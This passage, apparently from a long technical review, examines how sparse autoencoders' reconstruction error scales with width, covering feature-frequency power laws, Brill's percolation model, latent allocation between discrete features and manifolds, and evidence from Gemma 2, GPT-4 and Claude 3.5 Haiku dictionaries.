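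Dorrell tested the main condition on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small with a penalty. Among about 3,700 frequently used latents, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, usually as nested pairs. For example, a latent for French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" fired. So whether two latents are nested depends partly on the text. This fits the frequency account's claim that the data determine what an autoencoder learns, but it also means that the latents are not a list of the model's features independent of the text.

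According to the theory, if an input activates two latents, a single latent pointing directly at that input would reproduce it with a smaller penalty. Given enough latents, the optimum therefore splits the data until every ray (every distinct direction from a central point) has its own latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* states in its conference abstract that splitting can stop once the latents cover all the rays. For activations with varied mixtures of features, that could take nearly as many latents as there are inputs, so the error would keep falling after every feature had a latent.

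This theory covers a different training objective from the one that predicts parents return in wide autoencoders, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. With a sparsity penalty, merging a parent with its child always lowers the penalty. With TopK, merging has no benefit when k is at least the number of features present, because leaving a slot unused doesn't improve the loss. Peng and colleagues therefore suspect that Anthropic's autoencoders, which use a penalty, are too sparse to separate parents from children. The GPT-4 autoencoders used TopK, so Dorrell's conditions don't strictly apply to them. But at k = 32 they may well have had fewer active latents than features present, which would restore much of the incentive to merge.

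## Dividing latents among features that are manifolds

Some features span more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found the days of the week arranged in a loop and colours spread over a curved surface in the activations of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the positions in between seem to affect the model's behaviour.

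A latent has one direction, so it can match only one point of the loop, up to scaling. Adding latents gives a closer fit to the whole loop. Each extra latent can either improve the fit to a manifold that already has latents or cover a rarer feature that has none. Michaud and colleagues model this choice by adapting a theory that Ari Brill, an independent researcher, had developed for neural networks in general.

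### Brill's clusters

The quantization model assumes that the frequencies of skills follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive one. Brill models every possible input to a network as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and joins two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Since the format of an input has little to do with its meaning, Brill treats the joins as random. Percolation theory, the mathematics of random connections on a grid, describes the clusters of joined points.

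All the clusters are finite when the probability of joining is below a critical value, and above that value one cluster grows with the grid and dominates. At the critical probability, on a grid with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters with s points is proportional to s^(−5/2), and each cluster is a fractal of dimension 4. Brill argues that real datasets are probably near this point, because far below it there is little to generalise from and far above it learning is very inefficient. Each cluster is one function to learn, and its share of the loss is proportional to its size.

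Clusters with at least s points contain a share s^(−1/2) of all points. Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to this share, which makes size fall as rank^(−2). This gives 1 + α = 2, so α = 1.

This step looks like an error, because a rank is a number of clusters, while the share is a fraction of points. Only one cluster in 1,000 has 100 points or more, but those clusters hold a tenth of all the points. If we count clusters, rank is proportional to s^(−3/2), so size falls as rank^(−2/3) and α = −1/3. A model that has learned the N largest of M clusters then has an error of about 1 − (N/M)^(1/3), which is the finite-list formula for a negative α. The resulting slope of −0.67 lies between the two Gemma Scope slopes, but this could easily be a coincidence, because latent frequencies can be far from feature frequencies.

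Brill's simulations agree with α = 1, but they grow each cluster outward from a single starting point. This procedure picks clusters in proportion to their size, so it builds α = 1 into the data. The rest of the theory works for any α.

### The number of pieces a manifold needs

For the loss on a single cluster, Brill uses a result from Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function on a manifold with δ dimensions, and can use n pieces to do it. (Brill writes D for the dimension, but D is the discovery count here.) If the pieces are small cubes of side h, covering the manifold takes h^(−δ) of them, so

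h = n^(−1/δ)

If each piece is constant, the error inside a cube is proportional to h, so the squared error is proportional to h² = n^(−2/δ). A linear piece also matches the function's local slope, so the remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to h², which makes the squared error proportional to h⁴ = n^(−4/δ). In general, the squared error is proportional to n^(−c/δ), with c = 2 for constant pieces and c = 4 for linear ones. Networks with ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions, so Sharma and Kaplan expect c = 4.

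The exponent falls with δ because halving h requires 2^δ times as many pieces. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/δ as a lower limit on the exponent, since a network can learn an unusually simple function faster. For language models, they cite a loss exponent of about 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but they directly measured at least 90. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) gives a simple example whose exponent differs from 4/δ.

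For an autoencoder, c should depend on how many latents are active on the manifold at once. One active latent can only reconstruct points along its own direction, so it behaves like a constant piece. On a unit circle with n evenly spaced latents and one active, the average squared error is about π²/(3n²), or 3.3% with ten latents and 0.8% with twenty. Several active latents can reconstruct any point on a flat patch, so for a typical curved manifold they behave like a linear piece.

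The tiling exponent is then β = c/δ. A value of 0.18 would require a manifold with about 11 dimensions if c = 2, or 22 if c = 4.

### The allocation problem

Michaud and colleagues replace Brill's clusters with features and units of network capacity with latents. They make three assumptions:

- Each latent is active only when one particular feature is present.
- The latent's direction lies in the subspace that this feature occupies.
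- The subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

Under these assumptions, the errors on different features are perpendicular vectors, so their squared lengths add up. The sparsity penalties also add up. The average loss is therefore a sum over features,

loss = sum of p_i × L_i(n_i), where the n_i add up to N

Here n_i is the number of latents assigned to feature i, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on that feature when it is present. A discrete feature has a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one. For a manifold, Michaud and colleagues assume L_i(n_i) = n_i^(−β), with the same β for every feature.

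Suppose a manifold is present on 10% of inputs, has β = 0.05, and already has 1,000 latents. One more latent lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000^(−1.05), or about 3.5 in a million. Giving a first latent to a discrete feature that occurs on fewer than about 3.5 inputs in a million would lower the loss by less, so the manifold gets the latent. As the manifold gets more latents, this threshold falls, and rarer features start to get latents.

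At the best allocation, one more latent must be worth the same on every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. Calling this common value μ (the Lagrange multiplier of the problem), the condition is

β × p_i × n_i^(−(1 + β)) = μ

Solving for n_i with p_i proportional to i^(−(1 + α)) gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1 + β)) ∝ i^(−r), with r = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

When β is small, r is close to 1 + α, so each feature gets latents almost in proportion to its frequency. The allocation stops at rank D, where n_i has fallen to about 1. This makes n_i = (D/i)^r, and the total number of latents is

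N = D^r × (sum of i^(−r) for i up to D)

Brill's theory and the adaptation both use this cutoff, which is slightly too generous. A loss of n^(−β) equals 1 at n = 1, so the first latent on a manifold doesn't reduce the loss. At the exact optimum, each discovered feature has at least (1 + β)^(1/β) latents, which is about 2.7 for β = 0.05. Using the exact optimum lowers D by a constant factor without changing any exponent.

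Brill tested the allocation rule on 316 simulated clusters, using a model that predicts each point from its nearest known neighbour. Among 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity, the best were close to the predicted one. Each cluster's loss followed the expected power law only after an initial plateau, which took between 1 and about 20 units to get past. If real manifolds have similar plateaus, an autoencoder would cover fewer of them than the formula implies.

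### The two regimes

Substituting the allocation into the loss gives, up to a constant factor,

error ≈ N × D^(−(1 + α)) + D^(−α)/α

The first term comes from features with latents and the second from features without latents. The sum in the formula for N determines how each term depends on N. This sum grows without limit if r < 1 and converges if r > 1. Since r < 1 exactly when α < β, there are two regimes.

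If α < β, the sum is about D^(1 − r)/(1 − r). Then N is about D/(1 − r), which gives

D ≈ N × (β − α)/(1 + β)

The discovery count D is proportional to N, both terms of the error fall as N^(−α), and w = α as in the discrete case. But the constant of proportionality can be small. With α = 0.18, D is about 21% of N for β = 0.5 and less than 6% for β = 0.25.

If β < α, the sum approaches a constant, so N is proportional to D^r and

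D ∝ N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

The first term of the error falls as N^(−β) and the second falls faster, so w = β for large N. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological because the share of latents that go to new features tends to zero as N grows. In both regimes, the width exponent is the smaller of α and β.

When α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, D grows as N^0.7, so ten times the width yields about five times the features. An autoencoder with a million latents would find about 7,500 features, and one with ten million would find about 37,500. In each case, about a third of the latents go to the most common feature. The tenfold increase in width lowers the error by only 11%.

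### A single manifold with 97 million latents

The derivation assumes every feature has the same loss curve, but one manifold feature is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues gave only the most frequent feature a loss of n^(−β) and made all the others discrete. With β well below α, a simulated autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

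The balance condition reproduces this result. If the manifold has n latents and the rarest discovered feature has rank D, the gains are equal when

β × n^(−(1 + β)) = D^(−(1 + α))

With β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, D is about 2.9 million, so the manifold takes about 97% of the latents. Its share is smaller in narrower autoencoders. At a width of 131,072, about 19% of the latents would go to discrete features.

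The result is very sensitive to α. With α = 0.18 and the same manifold, about 35 million latents go to the manifold and 65 million to discrete features. This is still the pathological regime because β is below α, but the share of new features shrinks too slowly to matter much at practical widths. How serious the problem is therefore depends on the feature frequencies, which are poorly measured, as well as on the manifolds.

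Sharma and Kaplan similarly predict that when an ordinary network's task splits into separate manifolds whose losses add up, the manifold with the most dimensions determines the overall exponent. Their experiments supported this. The average β over all features would therefore be a poor guide to a wide autoencoder's error, which depends mainly on the common manifolds with the smallest β.

### Overlapping features

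Real features cannot all be perpendicular, and manifolds increase the overlap because each one spans several dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues describe activations as sums of manifolds whose subspaces can have more dimensions in total than the activation space. The errors on different manifolds are then no longer perpendicular, so the loss has cross terms that the allocation model omits. A latent that improves the fit to one manifold can worsen the fit to another.

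Latents also do not always belong to one feature. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on mixtures of 48 artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. When k was very small, unrelated manifolds shared latents. When k was around 4, a compact group of latents spanned each manifold, and at larger k many redundant latents fired on each point. The loss curve L_i(n_i) therefore depends on k, so β can change with k even when the features stay the same.

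### Penalties and fixed sparsity

The loss in the allocation model includes a sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues made the main measurements of w using TopK autoencoders, with a fixed k and no penalty. Templeton and colleagues included a penalty but plotted the loss against computing power. Neither set of curves therefore measures the quantity in the model.

Even for a circle, it matters whether the autoencoder limits the number of active latents to k or penalizes the sum of their activations. Four latents, pointing along two perpendicular directions and their opposites, can reproduce every point on the circle exactly with two active at a time. If k allows both, more latents cannot reduce the error, and the circle behaves like a discrete feature that needs four latents. If k allows only one, tiling the circle with n latents reduces the error as n^(−2). Under a penalty, more latents still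 help, because the activations for a unit circle sum to 4/π (about 1.27) on average with four latents and approach 1 with a very large number. Tiling can therefore cut the penalty by up to 21%.

With a fixed k, features also share a limited number of active latents. If an input contains 50 features and k = 50, there is one active latent per feature on average, so using two for a circular feature leaves at least one other feature without any. The loss is then no longer a sum of separate terms for each feature, so the Lagrange solution is only an approximation.

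This competition may explain why w rises with k. In the regime where w = β, a larger k allows more active latents per manifold, which could move c from 2 towards 4 and increase β by up to a factor of 2. The GPT-4 exponent rises by a factor of 1.4 between k = 32 and k = 128, well within that limit. In the regime where w = α, the exponent would still be independent of k. This explanation is a conjecture, and it requires common manifolds with at least 11 dimensions that keep benefiting from extra latents.

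### Widths too small for the formulas

The exponents α and β describe the limit of large N, and convergence is slow when they are close together. Brill shows that when α and β are nearly equal, or both are small, the discovery count is approximately

D ≈ N / ln(N / ln N)

For N = 131,072, this gives a D of about 11% of N. The share falls slowly as N grows, so D is not proportional to N, nor is it a clear power of N.

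The slope of the error is affected too, and is only 0.11 between widths of 131,072 and 1,048,576 when α = β = 0.18. A slope of 0.18 over this range would require both exponents to be about 0.26. A measured w can therefore be well below both α and β, and when they are close, one cannot tell from a fit over such a range which is smaller. Even the regime can be hard to recognise at these widths, because D grows 6.7-fold when N grows eightfold, which is close to proportional.

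### Brill's α = 1 against measured exponents

If α were 1 and every feature were discrete, doubling the width would halve the error. The fitted GPT-4 exponents of 0.16 to 0.22 imply that doubling reduces the reducible part by only 11% to 14%. Other measured exponents are similar. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports 0.12 to 0.17 for k between 16 and 64, and Zaher and colleagues found values within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 exponent at the same relative depth in Gemma 2. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.16 for cross-layer transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but have latents that read from one layer and help reconstruct the outputs of several. That fit uses k = 10 per layer and widths from 8,192 to 32,768, and has no error floor term.

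Treating features as manifolds does not correct the prediction if the manifolds have Brill's dimension of 4. Then β is 0.5 for constant pieces and 1 for linear ones, so the predicted w is at least 0.5, more than twice the largest GPT-4 value. Keeping α = 1 and lowering β to 0.18 would match the measurements, but the manifolds would need 11 or more dimensions.

The corrected value, α = −1/3, fits no better. With about 3 million clusters, it gives a slope of 0.18 at a width of 131,072 and 0.78 at 1,048,576. But percolation theory describes a network's training inputs, and the features in one layer's activations could have quite different frequencies. The mismatch is therefore evidence against using Brill's α for autoencoders, but not against the allocation model, in which Michaud and colleagues treat α as a free parameter.

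### Counting features instead of error

For large N, w is the smaller of α and β, so swapping their values leaves w unchanged. The table gives four cases in which w approaches 0.18, calculated from the allocation formulas with a cutoff of one latent per feature. The slope is an average over the range between the two widths.

| α | β | Slope of the error | D at N = 131,072 | D at N = 1,048,576 | Growth in D |
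|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | all features discrete | 0.18 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 | 8.0 times |
| 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 31,000 | 239,000 | 7.7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 3,600 | 18,200 | 5.0 times |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 680 | 2,300 | 3.4 times |

These slopes are too similar to distinguish with any realistic fit, but the number of features found by the wider autoencoder varies from 2,300 to more than a million. The height of the error curve does not distinguish the cases either, since at a width of 131,072 the normalised error is 0.25 for α = 0.18 and β = 0.5, and 0.24 with the two values swapped.

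The fitted floor makes w even less informative. The error on a manifold with β = 0.05 falls by only 10% when the width grows eightfold, so a fit would probably assign most of that error to the floor. The remaining error, from discrete features, could have a much larger exponent. Manifolds with β = 0.05 could therefore be common even if the measured w is 0.18, although the formula w = β seems to rule this out.

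The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, which found that common concepts get latents before rare ones, does not distinguish the regimes either. In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest discovered feature is proportional to D^(−(1 + α)). Substituting the formula for D in each regime gives N^(−(1 + w)), where w is the smaller of α and β. Templeton and colleagues measured a threshold roughly inversely proportional to the number of live latents, which favours a small w. This is evidence for a small α only if tiling is unimportant.

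Measuring how D grows would be enough to distinguish the cases. Even a method that missed a constant share of the features would show whether D grows eightfold or fivefold when N grows eightfold, but it would have to recognise which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which assigns each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to, after accounting for how often each fires. Latents that tile a manifold should rarely fire together, and latents that jointly span it should often do so, so strong couplings of either sign indicate a group.

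This method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from an autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B, without using labels. It also found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions worked less well, because latents on different parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable when latents respond to several things at once. They applied it to only one autoencoder, so they do not report how the number of groups changes with width.

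The count may also depend on the penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studies small networks trained on three known tasks, using autoencoders from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a penalty coefficient of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off as the autoencoder grew, though a coefficient of 10 suppressed features entirely. With 0.01, the number kept rising, which the paper attributes to splitting. If the same happened in a language model, a weak penalty could make D seem to keep pace with N even in the pathological regime. The growth in D could therefore identify the regime only if it were similar at several penalties.

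## Whether autoencoders keep adding latents to a manifold

Tiling slows the discovery of new features only if the tiling exponent β is smaller than α. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure β by training autoencoders on one artificial manifold at a time, so every latent had the same feature to reconstruct. They trained each autoencoder for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points, with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001.

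### Circles and spheres of fixed radius

The simplest manifold was the unit circle. ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on activations could lower their loss slightly by tiling the circle with latents. The team illustrated this with 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents tiled the circle.

With an ideal encoder, the gain comes almost entirely from the penalty. The average sum of activations is 4/π for four latents, and for n evenly spaced latents it is

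tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The penalty is 1.055 times its limiting value with 8 latents and 1.006 times with 24. With n latents, the excess over 1 is roughly π²/(3n²), so it falls with an exponent of 2, and adding latents beyond 24 can reduce the penalty by less than 1%.

Autoencoders used far more latents on spheres with more dimensions. With λ = 0.1, the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, the slope of the loss between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a β of about 0.05. At that slope, using a hundred times as many latents lowers the loss by only 21%.

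### What a slope of 0.05 measures

The loss in these experiments is the squared error plus the penalty. If the activations add up to s, the reconstruction has length at most s, so the loss on a point of length 1 is at least (1 − s)² + λs. The minimum of this expression over s is λ − λ²/4, which is 0.0975 for λ = 0.1, so the loss can't go below that value however many latents the autoencoder has.

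This constant doesn't affect the allocation of latents, which depends only on how much the next latent would reduce the loss, so the relevant exponent is that of the excess over the minimum loss. For an ideal encoder, the excess depends on how closely a solid with its corners at the latent directions approximates the sphere. It shrinks as n^(−2/δ), where δ is the dimension of the sphere's surface. A sphere in eight-dimensional space has δ = 7, so the exponent is 0.29. In six-dimensional space it is 0.4.

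A slope of 0.05 is compatible with an exponent of 0.29 if about 17% of the loss is excess, since the slope equals the exponent times that share. The loss in the middle of the measured range would then be about 0.118. Estimating the excess for 1,000 evenly spaced directions gives a similar share.

The distinction matters for wide autoencoders. In the simulation with α = 0.5 and one dominant manifold, suppose the manifold's loss is a constant plus an excess that falls with exponent 0.29, matched to the measured slope at 1,000 latents. The autoencoder with 100 million latents then discovers about 37 million features instead of 3 million, though the manifold still takes most of the latents. With α = 0.18, the manifold would no longer be in the pathological regime, because 0.29 is larger than 0.18.

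### Letting the radius vary

A language model can represent a concept strongly or weakly, so points on a real manifold probably lie at different distances from the origin. Michaud and colleagues imitated this by sampling points at distances between 0.5 and 2. The loss then levelled off at about 2d latents for a manifold in a d-dimensional subspace. The autoencoders probably learned a basis, with two latents for each dimension because a latent cannot take negative values. In the allocation model, such a manifold behaves like a discrete feature that needs 2d latents.

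They repeated the experiments with JumpReLU, an activation function that outputs a latent's value only when it exceeds a learned threshold. The loss again levelled off at about 2d latents when the radius varied. These runs used a different penalty, proposed by Anthropic and based on the hyperbolic tangent of the activation times a constant. With the constant set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.0997 for an activation of 1 and 0.197 for an activation of 2, so it is almost proportional to the activation, as in the ReLU runs. The agreement therefore shows that the threshold makes little difference, but it gives little evidence about other penalties.

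Tiling should still lower the loss when a manifold varies radially. A latent pointing along a ray can reproduce every point on the ray, and tiling lowers the penalty by the same proportion at every distance. Dorrell's theory, which assumes an ideal encoder, therefore predicts that a wide enough dictionary gives each ray its own latent.

The obstacle is the ReLU encoder. A latent fires when w · x + b is positive, and a negative b restricts it to a small region of a unit sphere. If the latent also has to fire on a point in its own direction at distance 0.5 from the origin, b can be no lower than −0.5 times the length of w. At distance 2, the latent then fires on every direction within 76 degrees of its own, barely narrower than the 90 degrees of a latent in a basis. JumpReLU has the same limit because its threshold is also fixed.

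With b = 0, tiling with more latents does not reduce the average penalty. Exact reconstruction of a sphere in d dimensions requires the lengths of the encoder vectors w to add up to at least 2d, and the average penalty is proportional to this sum. A basis of 2d latents already reaches the minimum.

How narrow a latent can be depends on how much the radius varies. The limit is 26 degrees to each side if the smallest radius is 90% of the largest, and 60 degrees if it is half the largest. Michaud and colleagues cite *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the radius varies in real models, but they chose the 0.5 to 2 range themselves.

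They regard the plateau as probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling, but the argument may not apply to TopK. A TopK encoder selects latents by comparing their scores with one another. If b = 0, doubling the length of x doubles every score, so the same latents are selected. The encoder can therefore tile a manifold with any amount of radial variation. The GPT-4 autoencoders used TopK, but the toy experiments did not include it.

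### The similarity of neighbouring latents

Latents packed closely on a manifold should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For each latent, they found its highest cosine similarity with any other latent. These similarities were well above what random directions would give, but few were close to 1.

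Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. The team examined them in one autoencoder with about 262,000 latents, of which 121 were active on average. Each of the highly similar latents had a dead neighbour, which did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing up a manifold. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. The team speculated that the autoencoder started to tile a manifold during training, but the latents became too close and the penalty killed one of each pair.

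The result was different for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network. The team trained a ReLU autoencoder with 7,680 latents and λ = 1 on one of its layers, and a meaningful fraction of the latents had a very similar neighbour. This could be tiling or duplication. Two identical latents that split one activation incur the same total penalty as a single latent, so the penalty does little to remove duplicates.

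The Gemma Scope result is good evidence against dense tiling of curves, because 26 evenly spaced latents on a circle are enough to give neighbours a similarity above 0.97. It is weaker evidence about higher-dimensional manifolds, which are the ones with a small β. With 10,000 latents on a sphere in eight-dimensional space, neighbours would have a similarity of only about 0.83 if they were evenly spaced and 0.94 if they were random. Even random placement would need more than 100,000 latents to reach 0.97. An autoencoder could therefore use thousands of latents on such a manifold without producing a peak near 1.

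### Counting the latents on known manifolds

A more direct test is to find a manifold in a language model and count its latents. Engels and colleagues found manifolds by grouping latents whose directions had a high cosine similarity, reconstructing the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days of the week and for months in two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and also for years in GPT-2 small.

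They also explain why an autoencoder would tile a circle. Two latents could span its plane, but both would have to be active on almost every point, and a penalty on the number of active latents discourages this. The penalty is λ for one active latent and 2λ for two. Tiling a unit circle with n latents gives an error of about π²/(3n²), so at λ = 0.1 tiling has the lower total loss once the circle has six latents. Each latent added after that reduces the error by less.

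The best count of latents on a manifold comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already in the line. It represents counts from 1 to 150 along a curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance of the average activations. The researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, which is a relative of the autoencoder whose latents describe several layers at once.

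Ten of the latents tracked the character count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and latents for later positions covered wider ranges. For most counts, two were active. The ten reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latent directions. Ten is fewer than the 12 latents of a signed basis in six dimensions, although these latents tile the curve.

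To see whether larger dictionaries would put more latents on the manifold, Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes. All three had latents with very similar ranges. Some latents split by line width, with three covering roughly the same 20 to 45 characters but responding differently to short and long lines. The researchers conclude that pathological tiling does not occur in this setting.

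The allocation model predicts far more latents than were found on the curve. With β = 0.05, if the curve were the most frequent feature, a dictionary with 10 million latents would give it about 3 million for α = 0.18 and 9 million for α = 0.5. That β is wrong for a curve, whose loss should fall with an exponent near 2, but the formula for a circle with λ = 0.1 and α = 0.18 still predicts about 500 latents, 50 times too many. Noise may explain part of the gap. Probes trained to read the character count from the model's activations after the first layers were off by about five characters, so latents covering much narrower ranges would fit mostly noise.

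In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar latents in Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents. They chose four quantities that a model might track: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row of a table and the size of a number. For each, they took the 20 latents whose activation varied most with the quantity and counted those whose peak activation was more than three times their mean. The table gives the count at the layer where it was highest.

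| Quantity | Selective latents, Gemma 2 2B | Selective latents, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Indentation | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Table row | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Size of a number | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

These counts cannot exceed 20, and the method excluded any latent active on 5% of tokens or fewer. Fine tiles would fire rarely, so the filter would remove many of them. The results show that a modest number of latents respond to particular values, but not how many latents a manifold receives. For number size, the activations did not form a clear curve, and none of the selective latents' activations rose or fell steadily as the number increased.

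### Spanning, tiling and the mixture of the two

Bhalla and colleagues name three ways that latents can represent a manifold. In capture, a few latents span the manifold's subspace and fire together. In shattering, latents tile the manifold, and each region has its own latents. In dilution, several overlapping latents fire at every point, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

They prove that capture follows if the autoencoder has one latent per dimension of the subspace, reconstructs the manifold well, and has latent directions that are not too similar. For a circle, the last condition requires every pair of latents in the dictionary to have a cosine similarity below 1/3. Eight latents spaced evenly around a circle have a similarity of 0.71 with their neighbours, so the guarantee no longer applies once an autoencoder has tiled a manifold.

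In their experiment with 48 artificial manifolds, each input was the sum of four, and k ranged from 3 to 25. They tested capture by measuring how well each manifold could be reconstructed from a few latents, about as many as its subspace has dimensions. The score peaked near k = 4. This is surprisingly low because most of the shapes lie in two to four dimensions, so spanning four of them takes about ten active latents. A second method, based on which latents fire together, gave the clearest groups at k between 8 and 16, so the best k for capture is uncertain.

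All the autoencoders in this experiment had 512 latents, or about 11 per manifold, so the experiment cannot show whether wider autoencoders would keep adding latents to a manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* presents the same experiments for a wider audience, so it isn't independent evidence.

The team then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They added latents to the reconstruction of each known manifold one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace, which they interpret as dilution. On the manifold for years, most autoencoders had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Ten latents for digits and twenty for decades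 could identify any of 200 years, so even a finely resolved manifold may not need a latent for every value.

These autoencoders do not provide a usable value of β either. For TopK at k = 128, doubling the width raised the unexplained variance from 13.9% to 15.2%. A wider autoencoder that has converged should do at least as well, so this one was probably undertrained. Some of the other designs improved slightly with the extra width.

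Replacing single latents with groups does not prevent splitting. A block-sparse featurizer is an autoencoder whose units are blocks of several directions, so one block could in principle represent a whole manifold. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), some artificial manifolds still split among several blocks, even when the features were independent. Using 128 blocks, the same as the number of features, made no difference compared with using 256 or 512. Each input contained four features, and with k = 8 active blocks every feature split. Having more active blocks than the input has features seems to encourage splitting more than having extra blocks overall.

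### Comparing β with measured width exponents

In the allocation model, a common manifold with β = 0.05 makes w approach 0.05 in wide autoencoders, well below the published exponents of 0.12 to 0.18. This gap may not rule out the pathological regime, because w may get close to 0.05 only at widths far beyond practical ones. The table gives the slope of the total error for the simulated case, in which the most frequent feature has a loss of n^(−0.05) and all others are discrete with equal magnitudes.

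| α | Manifold's share of the variance | Slope from N = 3,072 to 12,288 | Slope from N = 131,072 to 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.18 | 16% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The first range of widths matches that of the text-embedding autoencoders, whose slopes were between 0.12 and 0.18. With α = 0.5, the manifold would make the curve too shallow. With α = 0.18, the slope of 0.13 lies within the observed range, so the measurements do not exclude such a manifold, provided that a long tail of rare features also contributes to the error.

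The GPT-4 exponents are harder to compare, because the fitted floor could hide such a manifold. At k = 50 and a width of 131,072, the slope of the total GPT-4 error, including the floor, is about 0.09, between the values in the two rows of the table.

The toy loss also can't be compared fairly with the published errors, because it includes a penalty that they leave out. For a unit circle with λ = 0.1 and an ideal encoder, going from four latents to a very large number lowers the total loss by about 0.025, of which only 0.0025 is reconstruction error. This tiling would therefore barely show in a curve of reconstruction error against width.

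The missing experiment would therefore train TopK autoencoders on a toy manifold with a realistic spread of radii, keeping k fixed and increasing the width to at least 10,000. For a sphere in eight-dimensional space with one active latent, the error should fall as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of about 0.29, once there are enough latents. This exponent is larger than the GPT-4 exponents at every published k, so tiling such a manifold would not by itself explain why those curves are so shallow.

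## Activation geometry and the exponents of 68 Gemma 2 layers

It is hard to isolate one manifold in a language model and measure how its error falls as it gets more latents, so Zaher and colleagues treat all the activations at one layer as a single cloud of points, measure the cloud's shape, and test whether the shape predicts that layer's width exponent. They use 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on the residual stream, 312 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

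The exponents of 68 Gemma 2 layers are harder to predict than that of the single GPT-4 layer. All layers of a model process the same text, so a theory that derives the exponent from text statistics alone would predict the same exponent for every layer.

### The exponent of each layer

Most layers have autoencoders of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 in the 9B model, with several sparsity levels at each. For every token, Zaher and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation. They average these values after discarding the highest and lowest 5%, because a few tokens with unusual lengths would otherwise dominate the average. The autoencoders' sparsity levels don't match, so the team interpolates between them to estimate the error at a common k.

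They then fit a surface to each layer's errors:

log L = a₀ + a₁ log N + a₂ log k + a₃ log N log k

which gives a width exponent of

w(k) = −(a₁ + a₃ log k)

This formula has no floor term because two widths are too few to distinguish a floor from a power law. The fitted w is therefore the slope of the total error, including any floor.

At k = 50, the exponent starts high at the input, falls to a minimum in the middle layers, and rises to a peak of about 0.15 near five sixths of the way through the model. The GPT-4 exponent at the same relative depth is 0.18.

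This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4 value comes from a fit with a floor. The raw slope of the GPT-4 curve between the same widths is only about 0.10. The gap widens if we fit both models with a floor. In the three layers of the 2B model where a floor could be fitted, w is between 0.38 and 0.40 at k = 50, about twice the GPT-4 value. Engels and colleagues also fitted a floor to layer 20 of the 9B model and found an exponent of about 0.32. None of these four layers is exactly at five sixths of its model's depth, but the fits suggest that reducible error falls considerably faster in Gemma 2 than in GPT-4.

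### Four measures of shape

The first measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a point's local position within the cloud. A crumpled sheet of paper in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of two. The estimate compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In δ dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows as r^δ, so the two distances become more alike as δ increases. The second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first in 2 dimensions and 1.035 times as far in 20 dimensions.

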